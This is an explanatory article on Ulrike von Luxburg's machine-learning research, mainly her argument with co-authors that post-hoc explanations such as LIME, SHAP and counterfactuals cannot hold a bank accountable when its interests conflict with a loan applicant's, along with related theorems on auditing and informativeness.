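# Ulrike von Luxburg on post-hoc explanations and AI regulation

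## Von Luxburg's work and the explanation methods she studies

Ulrike von Luxburg is a German computer scientist and professor of machine learning theory at the University of Tübingen. She studies what can be proved mathematically about learning algorithms, including when they fail. Much of her recent work is on explanation algorithms, which give reasons for a decision that another program has already made. With co-authors from computer science, law and philosophy, she argues that such explanations cannot be used to hold a model's owner to account when the owner and the person affected by the decision have opposing interests. This matters to lawmakers because European rules on automated decisions require transparency, and some researchers have proposed explanation algorithms as a way to provide it.

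Von Luxburg trained as a mathematician in Konstanz, Grenoble and Tübingen, and finished her doctorate in 2004 at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. According to the University of Tübingen's *CV and awards* page, she then headed a data mining group at a Fraunhofer institute in Darmstadt, led a Max Planck research group on learning theory from 2007, and held a chair in Hamburg from 2012 until she moved to Tübingen in 2015. Her best-known work is on spectral clustering, a way of sorting data into groups. Her 2007 tutorial on the method won the Bernoulli Society's prize for survey articles in 2022/23. With the neuroscientist Philipp Berens, she leads the research cluster "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", which started in 2019. The German Research Foundation renewed the cluster in May 2025 for another seven years (University of Tübingen, *We Made It*, 2025), and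 the second funding phase began in 2026. Its members plan to work on the reliability, robustness and interpretability of learning methods, as well as on their use in the sciences.

### Clustering, where nobody holds the right answer

Suppose an online retailer wants to find groups of customers who shop alike. The algorithm has to identify the groups and their members from the purchases alone. Spectral clustering does this in four steps, which von Luxburg (2007) describes in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* roughly as follows.

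1. Draw a graph. Each customer is a point, and a line joins two customers whose purchases resemble each other. The closer the resemblance, the larger the weight on the line.
2. Turn the graph into a matrix, the Laplacian L = D − W. W contains the weights, and D has each customer's total weight on its diagonal.
3. Choose a number of groups, k, and compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per customer, so every customer now has k numbers. Treat these as new coordinates.
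4. Run k-means, a simple standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, on the new coordinates.

The third step works because of what the Laplacian measures. If each customer i is given a number uᵢ, then u′Lu = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)², which is small only if customers joined by a heavy line have nearly equal numbers. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are the assignments that keep this sum small. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, the eigenvalue zero occurs exactly k times and all customers in one piece are mapped to the same point. If a few weak lines connect the pieces, the points spread into clumps, which k-means finds easily.

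A user has to decide a good deal before any of this starts, such as whether to join each customer to a fixed number of nearest neighbours or to everyone within a fixed distance. In 2007 von Luxburg knew of no theoretical results on how that choice affects the outcome, and her group later wrote a paper on the question. (The tutorial has its critics too. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) recommends it as an overview but warns students that some of its claims about approximation guarantees are incorrect.)

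A different graph may therefore produce different groups. In *Clustering: Science or Art?*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) asked whether any general, scientifically sound procedure could rank clustering algorithms. They concluded that the question leaves out what matters most, which is why the user clusters the data and what the user means to do with the result. A retailer who wants to target advertising and one who wants to plan deliveries may need different groups from the same records, and neither set is the true one. Clustering also has no correct labels against which to count mistakes, unlike classification, where an algorithm learns from labelled examples.

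The three still wanted clustering to be evaluated, with separate methods for separate uses and a taxonomy of clustering problems to keep the number of methods manageable. They called the search for a domain-independent "optimal" algorithm impossible. Guyon later joined Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) in drawing up recommendations for benchmarking clustering methods, so at least one of the three thought systematic comparison worthwhile.

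Ten years after the clustering paper, von Luxburg and her colleagues made the same point about explanation algorithms. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues, with von Luxburg as the senior computer scientist among them, argue that there is no "ground truth" explanation against which to check an algorithm. A method can be rejected if its output ignores the model altogether, but asking which of two plausible methods gives the more correct explanation is like asking which of two clusterings is more correct. The parallel is limited because the retailer knows what the groups are for and can choose accordingly, whereas a bank and an applicant it has turned down want an explanation for different purposes, and the 2022 argument depends on that conflict.

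### What learning theory is for

Statistical learning theory, the field von Luxburg comes from, began in the 1960s with the partly philosophical question of what justifies drawing conclusions from data. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) break this down into which tasks a computer can learn, what one must assume for learning to succeed, and which guarantees one can give. The standard framework assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution, but assumes nothing about the form of that distribution. A central worry is that a rule may fit its training examples perfectly but do badly on new ones, as when someone draws a wiggly curve through measurements that really lie near a straight line. The theory gives conditions under which the error on the training examples is a fair estimate of the error on new ones.

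On her homepage, von Luxburg describes her contribution as uncovering the implicit assumptions of algorithms, giving formal guarantees for some algorithms and proving that others systematically fail. The University of Tübingen's *Our research* page for her group gives examples of each. One kind of guarantee is consistency, which means that with unlimited data an algorithm's performance converges to the best possible. *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008) examines how the two main versions of that method behave as the sample grows. The negative results include papers on when random forests fail and on peer grading in a course on algorithms and data structures, where machine learning did no better than simple baselines. Most researchers in the field try to show that a method works in many cases, while her group looks for cases where it provably fails. Explanation algorithms were a natural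 subject because they rely largely on heuristics. A DFG research grant that began in 2025 funds complementary work to prove guarantees for these algorithms and find out which assumptions the proofs need.

In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, an experimental paper with no theorems, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) gave ChatGPT an undergraduate exam on algorithms and data structures, copied its answers onto an exam sheet by hand, and mixed the sheet in with those of about 200 students. The ten teaching assistants who graded the exams did not know that one was ChatGPT's. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 20.5 of 40 points, with 20 needed to pass; the average student got about 24. GPT-4 also got 24, but its answers were not graded blind. By late 2026 the strongest models have solved problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for decades, so a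 second-year exam is now a poor measure of what they can do.

### Explaining a refused loan

A bank describes each loan applicant by a list of numbers x, such as income, age, existing debts and perhaps a hundred more. A learning algorithm uses the records of past customers to produce a *decision function* f, which turns x into a decision or a score f(x). Suppose the score estimates the chance of repayment, the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5, and an applicant gets 0.35. If f is a large neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, nobody, including the bank's engineers, can follow how it arrived at 0.35. Such a function is called a *black box*. A simple function is also a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps its workings secret.

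A *local post-hoc explanation* is an account of that one refusal, which a separate algorithm computes after the decision. It is local because there is no general way to summarise everything a black box does. Such explanations appeal to the bank because it can use as complicated a model as it likes without having to disclose it. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce *feature attributions*, meaning a number for each feature's share in the decision.

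Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The algorithm creates many variants of the applicant by altering some features, and runs each variant through f. It then weights the variants by how close they are to the real applicant and fits a simple linear model to the scores, usually with a limit on the number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on income would mean that, among people similar to this applicant, a higher income goes with a higher score.

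So LIME replaces a complicated surface with a flat one that fits near a single point. The user decides how near by setting the width of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no flat surface fits if f bends sharply even close to the applicant. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Interpretable Machine Learning* page, the first theoretical analysis of LIME showed that with badly chosen parameters it can miss important features even when f is linear.

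LIME has had successes in its intended use, helping people decide whether to trust a model. Its inventors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. This is useful information for anyone building the classifier.

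SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. One starts from the average prediction, the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing, then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far each moves the expected prediction. Since the size of a step can depend on what came before it, SHAP averages over every possible order. Write v(S) for the expected prediction given the applicant's values for a set S of features. With d features in all, the attribution to feature i is

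φᵢ = Σ ( s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Added together, the attributions always equal the prediction minus the average prediction.

A made-up case with two features shows the arithmetic. The average score is 0.60 and the applicant's is 0.35. The expected score is 0.50 given only the applicant's income and 0.40 given only the debts. Income therefore lowers the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.05 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, −0.075. Debts lower the score by 0.20 if they come first and by 0.15 if they come second, so their attribution is −0.175. The two attributions add up to −0.25, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

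Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution with three reasonable-sounding properties: the attributions account for the whole prediction; a missing feature gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. This does not settle which attribution is correct, because the theorem applies only once someone has fixed v, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, and v is open to choice. For example, when the debts are unknown, one can average over the debts of people with this applicant's income or over everybody's. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the first way and allow the second as an approximation, because it is easier to compute. Twenty features already make more than a million sets, so software usually has to estimate the sum.

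A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change to the input that would have changed the decision, instead of assigning shares to features. The algorithm searches for a point x′ as close as possible to the applicant's x for which f gives the other decision. The bank can then tell the applicant that with 10,000 euros more income the loan would have been approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with European data protection law in view, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Different measures of distance lead to different advice, but the meaning of the answer is clear. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, contrast counterfactuals with feature attributions on this point: a counterfactual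 shows what would have to change for this one person, while the various attribution methods are all meant to measure a feature's "importance" but give answers too different for them to be measuring the same thing.

The alternative to all three is an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough to understand directly. The bank could decide loans with a short table that adds points for income and subtracts points for each missed payment, and a refused applicant could add up the score. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Indeed, for a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to each feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which anyone who has the weights and averages can calculate by hand. But a linear model with hundreds of features is as hard to understand as many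 black boxes. Banks also have a reason to resist simple models, because complex ones are often more accurate on large datasets. Bordt, Finck and colleagues expected that much of their criticism of post-hoc explanations would not apply to inherently interpretable models, though in 2022 they knew of no research on how such models fare when the parties have opposing interests.

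## Why explanations fail when interests conflict

An applicant whom a bank has turned down may want to show that the bank discriminated. The bank knows this when it prepares its explanation, and it wants its decision to stand. Bordt and colleagues call this an *adversarial context*, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. In a *cooperative context*, such as debugging or scientific research, both want the most useful explanation they can get. In 2022 they objected to local post-hoc explanations only in adversarial contexts, and expected the same algorithms to lead to interesting discoveries elsewhere. In *Explainability and Regulation*, the abstract of a talk, von Luxburg (2023) claims that most situations in which people request explanations are adversarial. If she is right, the objection still applies to most of them.

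Their argument comes down to five premises.

1. An explanation can build trust, or help someone contest a decision or get a better one next time, only if it is true.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision.
3. The provider can therefore choose among many plausible explanations.
4. In an adversarial context, the provider will choose one that protects the decision.
5. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations can test the decision function directly, so the explanations are redundant.

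If all five hold, a local post-hoc explanation cannot hold the bank to account.

### What the applicant needs from an explanation

Suppose the bank tells the applicant it refused her loan because of her income, when the real reason was her postcode. She may spend two years getting a raise and then be refused again. A false explanation doesn't help her contest the decision either, and the bank may even design it to make a challenge fail. People come to trust human experts by repeatedly asking for reasons and checking them, and experts have a motive to be honest because a lie would damage their credibility later. Bordt and colleagues point out that this stops working if nobody can test the explanation, or if the exchange happens only once. A loan applicant may well face both problems.

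Defenders reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the software highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. They add that human experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgement, and that human explanations are also biased and encourage overconfidence. Since medicine relies on human explanations anyway, they argue that software should not be held to a higher standard.

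They seem to be right about exactness. But the radiologist and the software company both want to find the lesion. A footnote in the same paper describes a case more like the bank's, in which a manager rejects a proposal citing lack of budget, when he really fears what the change would do to his own job. Lack of budget is a good justification, but finding the money would not change his mind. Hatherley and colleagues concede that insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action. So the applicant needs a sincere explanation, even if it isn't perfectly precise.

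In 2024, Bordt and colleagues responded to the comparison with people by arguing that human and algorithmic explanations are only superficially similar. An algorithmic explanation is a statistic, a few numbers that summarise a complicated function, and people usually need training to read it correctly. This does not fully answer the objection, since a loan officer with something to hide can also pick a convenient reason. But that does not justify trusting the algorithm's explanation, which also looks objective even though it depends on many choices the bank made.

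The first premise, however, doesn't account for explanations that are true but incomplete. "With 10,000 euros more income you would have got the loan" may be true and still be the one counterfactual, out of many, that the bank preferred to mention. That is enough for an applicant who can raise the money, but one who wants to contest the decision probably needs whatever the bank left out. To get that information, Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, proposes asking for two kinds of counterfactual. He values explanations as evidence about whether a past decision was fair. The first kind names things under the applicant's control that would have changed the decision, and the second names irrelevant attributes, such as membership of a group, that would not have changed it. A bank that had discriminated by group would have to lie to supply the second kind, whereas at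 present it can simply not mention group membership.

### Whether a model has a true reason

Some causes are missing from the data. If a model predicts a disease from age and blood pressure, an explanation algorithm may single out age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. This can happen even when everyone cooperates. The lack of a ground truth is a deeper problem because it remains even for the recorded features alone. Bordt and colleagues argue that LIME, SHAP and retraining the model without a feature are all reasonable ways to measure that feature's contribution, but that they give different results.

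Explanation methods may disagree simply because they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes this view and treats disagreement as unsurprising when methods compute different quantities. It proposes checking whether two conflicting methods explain the same output with the same features, comparing their reference points and how they treat missing features, and measuring each method's approximation error. It considers a conflict substantive only if it remains after these checks.

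Bordt and colleagues had anticipated the objection in a footnote, saying that the difference between the methods was exactly their point. In 2024 Bordt and colleagues gave a fuller answer by comparing feature attribution with computability. In the 1930s several mathematicians tried to define what it means for a function to be computable, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they had captured the intuitive idea. Feature attribution methods have not converged in this way.

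The protocol is good advice for researchers, and it weakens the second premise as worded. SHAP has a correct value once someone has fixed the settings and the reference data, but those choices remain open. A more accurate premise would be that "why was I refused?" stands for many questions, and the bank chooses which ones to answer.

### How far the answers differ

To see how much room this leaves, Bordt and colleagues ran standard explanation software on public datasets, using the recommended settings where there were any. One dataset, Adult-Income, describes people in the 1994 US census by 12 features, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Their gradient boosted tree, a model that combines many small decision trees, got 87% of the test cases right. They applied four methods to the same prediction about the same person: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and an attribution method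 based on DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while the DiCE-based method ranked capital gains first.

In the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, each person had more than 100 counterfactuals under a common black-box model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals found for a typical applicant with a boosted tree still worked on logistic regression, a simpler method with nearly the same accuracy (74% against 76%). A bank could thus change the advice its applicants get by switching models, with almost no loss of accuracy.

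Attributions depend on the model in the same way. On a diabetes dataset with 10 features, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their test predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, which has 30 features, the researchers trained one model on the real labels and another on random labels, which gave it nothing to learn. The first classified 96% of tumours correctly and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

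These are small tabular datasets that researchers have used for years, and none has more than 30 features. The plots in the main text cover only the first six people in each test set, so they show that large disagreements occur but not how often. Other work gives some idea of how common such disagreements are. Krishna and colleagues, who coined the term "disagreement problem" according to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that they found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. However, in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), which compares explanations across many models, no pair of methods disagreed strongly on every task and by every measure. A bank could not rely on switching between two particular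 methods to get a more convenient explanation, but it could try several methods.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Another changed only the entry for having a bank account, while a third changed all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex. By switching algorithms, the researchers could get any feature into the explanation.

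### How a feature can disappear

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference dataset, and the choice of that dataset can be enough to hide a feature. In a made-up example, the score is 2 × income + 3 × region, where region is 1 for one half of a town and 0 for the other. The applicant has income 3 and region 0, so her score is 6. Because the score is linear, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average, provided that SHAP fills in unknown features using everyone in the reference dataset.

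| Reference data | Average income | Average region | Attribution to income | Attribution to region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 4 | 0.5 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 | 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5 |
| Her own region | 3.5 | 0 | 2 × (3 − 3.5) = −1 | 3 × (0 − 0) = 0 |

Both rows are correct. The attributions in the first add up to −3.5, the difference between her score and the population's average of 9.5. Those in the second add up to −1, because her neighbours average 7. Region contributes nothing in the second row because everyone in that comparison has the same one. Yet with region 1 she would score 9, which would get her the loan if the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 8.

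Bordt and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a toy dataset of two groups. Restricting the reference data to one group moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. The bank could do this without tampering with anything, and could claim with some justification that it had compared similar cases.

### Whether the bank would take advantage

The experiments establish only that a provider has this freedom. Its incentives suggest that it would use it. Goethals and colleagues list several motives for doing so, including avoiding liability and making money, and describe methods that leave every explanation technically correct. LIME samples at random, so a provider can rerun it until it likes the result. DiCE lets its user specify which features a counterfactual may change, so a provider can leave out sex and ethnicity, and no explanation will mention them. A lender could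 also give easy advice to the customers it wants and discouraging advice to the others.

A bank that wants a refused applicant to come back with a stronger application gains by giving her sound advice about her income, even if it would never volunteer anything about her region. The same two parties can therefore share interests on one point and have opposing interests on another. Classifying whole situations as cooperative or adversarial tends to hide this. Medicine is also difficult to classify. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, their plain-language version of the argument, use cancer detection as an example of cooperation, because programmer, doctor and patient all want an early diagnosis. In the longer paper, Bordt and colleagues counted medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". Goethals and colleagues imagine a hospital that prefers explanations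 pointing to expensive treatments and an insurer that prefers explanations pointing to cheap ones.

Some of the best-known defences of post-hoc explanations concern clearly cooperative settings. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that imperfect explanations can yield scientific knowledge if researchers test the hypotheses they suggest, but explicitly restricts the case to accessible models used in science. This is consistent with the 2022 argument. Having many explanations can even help a loan applicant if she sees several of them. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, accordingly treat disagreement between explanations both as something a malicious provider can exploit and as a possible source of useful diversity.

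The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that every bank will always deceive. A weaker premise is enough. Von Luxburg's abstract states only that the provider "might" manipulate the explanation, and an applicant who cannot tell whether the bank has done so cannot rely on what it tells her.

### Whether a regulator could fix the method

The obvious remedy is to let someone other than the bank choose how to explain its decisions. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in each situation and independent auditors to enforce it. Until then, they want full disclosure of methods and settings. In the example above, requiring banks to use the whole population as reference data would restore the −1.5 for region. This rule would be a convention, but it could be worth enforcing even if it is not the only correct choice.

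The bank might still ignore the rule in private. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) responds directly to the 2022 paper with a cryptographic system designed to prevent this. The bank first publishes a commitment to its model, which hides the model's weights but stops the bank from swapping them later. With each decision, it sends the applicant a zero-knowledge proof, a small file which shows that it ran the agreed version of LIME on the committed model, without revealing the weights. LIME's random samples depend partly on a number supplied by the applicant, so the bank cannot keep drawing new ones until it likes the result. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking one took 0.12 seconds.

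That takes away much of the bank's freedom, but the bank still chooses the model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a bank from training a model to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations. Researchers had shown well before this that deliberate manipulation is possible. Many explanation algorithms query the model at artificial points unlike any real person, and a provider can change what the model does there without affecting any real decision. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* offers a way to detect such manipulation and defend against it. But a bank has little need for manipulation if two honestly trained models agree on 94% of cases and still yield different explanations. Bordt and colleagues ask how an examiner could object to a particular network that works well on the bank's data, and there is no obvious answer.

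*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This removes a source of confusion for developers. In an adversarial context, however, it gives the bank another setting to adjust, and agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are right.

### Testing the explanation or testing the model

Someone still has to check the bank's explanations. In the least transparent arrangement that Bordt and colleagues consider, an examiner can submit any real or invented application and receive the decision and its explanation, but she can't see the code or the training data. She can then check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. Raidl and colleagues call this a test of weak "sincerity" and expect it to miss more sophisticated deceptions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in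 *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that it may also take an exorbitant number of queries.

With the same access, she could ignore the explanations. She could test whether region matters by submitting an application twice, changing only the region. If the change flips the decision for one applicant in a hundred, 300 random pairs give her a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. Leben's second kind of counterfactual amounts to the same test, except that he wants the bank to report the result. She can also compare approval rates between groups on data she chooses. The 2022 paper concludes that the explanations are "useless" once an examiner can query the model.

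*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that this is an overstatement if the explanations are truthful. For a linear model, the shortest path from an applicant across the decision boundary runs in the direction of the model's weights. In the made-up example, the nearest point with a score of 8 has income 3.31 and region 0.46. No real person has a region of 0.46, but the changes of 0.31 in income and 0.46 in region are in the ratio 2 to 3, the same as the weights. A single counterfactual therefore reveals whether the model uses region. Explanations can also save effort with decision trees. On one tree trained on the Adult data, an examiner who saw the path behind each decision needed 11 queries on average to find out that the model used sex, compared with 248 using random pairs.

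All this assumes that the bank tells the truth. Yadav and colleagues also considered a provider who gives correct decisions but false explanations. They studied anchors, which are explanations that describe a region around the applicant where the decision stays the same. They found that if lying is likely, the examiner does better to test random pairs than to collect and verify anchors. So the redundancy argument mostly stands in an adversarial context. But a provider who answers every query from a substitute model defeats both approaches. To rule that out, the examiner needs something like a cryptographic commitment, or a trusted third party who holds the model.

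With full access to the code and training data, an examiner could catch tampering, but she would still have no correct explanation to compare the bank's with. Bordt and colleagues advise her to run her own tests in this case too. They admit that this could take a lot of staff and money, and that nobody yet knows which legal requirements such tests can cover. Methods for testing decisions directly are improving. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a measure that flags a hiring process if it favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone considered group membership. This could catch a bank that uses region in place of ethnicity, which an examiner would miss if she only changed the ethnicity on the form.

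A statistic about groups is of little help to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again. A counterfactual can show her, and an examiner can verify it with one query by entering the changed application and seeing whether the model approves it. The explanation is not redundant for this purpose, although the bank still chooses which of a hundred or more counterfactuals she receives.

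## What can be proved about explanations

The 2022 experiments tested particular algorithms on a few small datasets, which left open the possibility that other post-hoc explanation algorithms would do better. Von Luxburg and her colleagues have since proved theorems about how much an explanation can reveal, one of which is in SHAP's favour.

### The models SHAP explains exactly

Suppose the bank's score is a sum of curves, each depending on a single feature such as income, age or debts. The curves can have any shape. Statisticians call this a *generalized additive model*, or GAM. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved that SHAP recovers such a model exactly. The attribution to income is the height of the income curve at the applicant's income, minus the curve's average height, so anyone with SHAP values for enough applicants could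 redraw the curve. This holds even for strongly correlated features, provided that SHAP fills in unknown features using everyone in the reference data. If it uses only people who share the applicant's known features, the features have to be independent.

Most black boxes also contain interactions. Debts may matter more for people on low incomes, for example. SHAP has no separate number for an interaction, and divides each one evenly among the features involved:

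φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Here fᵢ is what feature i contributes alone, fᵢⱼ is what it contributes jointly with feature j, and so on up to all the features together. Contributions with opposite signs can cancel. In a made-up example, region r and employment type e each take the value +1 or −1, independently and equally often. The score is r − 2re, and the bank lends if it is positive. An applicant with r = 1 and e = 1 scores −1 and is refused. SHAP attributes 1 + ½ × (−2) = 0 to her region and ½ × (−2) = −1 to her employment. But with r = −1 she would score +1 and get the loan. The decision therefore depended on her region, yet its attribution is zero, although the bank used the whole population as reference data and manipulated nothing. In their paper on applied statistics, Bordt and colleagues list this as a common misreading of explanations, in which people assume that a model is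 fair because a protected feature has zero attribution.

Bordt and von Luxburg's remedy is a family of explanations called n-Shapley values, which give separate numbers to groups of up to n features. With n = 1 they are the ordinary SHAP values. With n = 2 the applicant would see +1 for region, 0 for employment and −2 for the pair, which is how the model works. n-Shapley values recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features. If n is the total number of features, they recover any function, but then the explanation has as many numbers as there are sets of features. They are also difficult to estimate. In a test with ten features, up to a million samples were enough to detect a seven-way interaction but not to measure it precisely.

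So the guarantee is most useful where it is least needed, because a bank with a GAM could simply publish the curves. Using a GAM might not lose the bank much accuracy. GAMs without interactions did fairly well on the four datasets Bordt and von Luxburg tried, though some other model was usually slightly better on the more complex datasets.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what SHAP does with other functions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose*, showed that eight methods, including LIME and the usual approximation of SHAP, all approximate the black box locally and differ only in how they define the neighbourhood and measure the error. Bordt and von Luxburg deny that Shapley values approximate the function locally, because the values do not depend on how it behaves close to the applicant. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the word "local",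 since SHAP's "neighbourhood" includes people who share a single feature value with her. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), who are outside von Luxburg's group, found in *Regional Explanations* that neither local Shapley values nor LIME can reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features.

### Checking explanations from the outside

An examiner who distrusts the bank can compare its explanations with its decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many applicants she would need for this comparison. In their setting, she receives a random sample of applicants and sees the data, the decision and the explanation for each one. She has no access to the model or the training data, and she cannot choose the applicants.

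They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the bank's decisions inside it. *Anchors* fit this description best. An anchor is a condition, such as "income below 30,000 euros and at least two missed payments", under which most people are supposed to get the same decision as the applicant. Its coverage is the share of the population that meets the condition, and its precision is the share of those people who get the same decision. LIME and gradient methods fit less directly, with a linear rule in a small ball around the applicant. SHAP does not fit, because nobody can say which region a SHAP explanation describes.

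The examiner chooses a tolerance, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many of the bank's explanations are wrong for more than 10% of the people in their region. To do this she has to find other applicants in the same regions. The *locality* of the explanations is the share of the population in the smallest region. If that region contains one person in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 applicants will probably include nobody else from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample she needs grows roughly as one divided by the locality. If her sample is smaller, then for any method she uses there are models and explanations for which her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also prove that a sample of about this size is enough. She can split it in two and use one half to check the explanations given to the other half.

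With many features, the regions can become extremely small. The proof uses an artificial population spread over three concentric spheres, where the model accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Any linear rule for a person on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. For d = 20, that is less than one person in a billion. Real loan data need not look like this, and according to the paper, anchors can still be both useful and auditable on tables with few features, but the problem will probably be severe for images.

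Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations, perhaps with the help of an NGO, can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy. They want an examiner with more access, though how much more is an open question. Being able to submit invented applications would already help a lot, because the examiner could place them inside the region she wanted to check. If the rule is wrong for one person in ten there, she has a 99% chance of finding an error with 44 random applications from the region. But she would need to know what realistic applications look like, and a rule that passes could still be misleading in other ways.

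### How much an honest explanation reveals

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what the applicant learns about the decision function if the bank is honest and its software computes every explanation exactly. Von Luxburg and Bordt jointly supervised the work. They conjectured that a function with useful local explanations everywhere must be simple.

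They represent what the applicant knows before she hears anything as a set F of possible decision functions. She might know that the bank uses a decision tree with at most three levels, or only that its function is differentiable. Then she learns her score f(x₀). The functions in F that would give her the same score form the set F_predict. When she receives the explanation, she can also discard every function that would not have produced it, or for which it would not be valid. The remaining functions form the set F_explain.

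It is not enough for the explanation to rule something out. The gradient of a decision tree, for example, is zero almost everywhere, because the score is constant between splits. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero can exclude the trees that split exactly at her own data, but this is of no use to her. Günther and colleagues therefore compare how complex the two sets are, using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n random applicants and toss a coin for each, writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Find the function in the set whose scores agree best with the coins, and average the agreement over many repetitions:

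Rₙ(F) = E [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

(Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum.) If scores lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match every sequence of tosses has complexity 1. A set with only one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function matches coin tosses only by chance. An explanation is *informative* if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict), meaning that the functions still possible after the explanation are less able to fit noise than those possible before it.

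If the applicant knows that the function is linear, her score and the gradient determine the whole function, so no explanation could be more informative. But the functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, and both are 0 at x = 0, yet their slopes there are 1 and 1 + 0.01 × 1000 = 11. Subtracting the sine gives a slope of −9, which suggests that more income would lower her score. The three functions are the same for practical purposes, but the gradient at 0 depends mostly on the wiggle. Unless the applicant can rule out such wiggles, she learns nothing from the gradient about other applicants. The proof uses the same idea. One takes the function that best fits the coin tosses and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ until it has the required slope there. This doesn't change its values at the sampled applicants, so the complexity stays the same.

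SHAP does no better, even though it averages over large parts of the population. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the function's overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any sample using tiny leaves that avoid all those points. A shallow tree can't, because a tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves. Counterfactuals are informative for shallow trees for the same reason. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves. The applicant's own score accounts for one and a counterfactual for another, so at most six remain to fit noise instead of seven.

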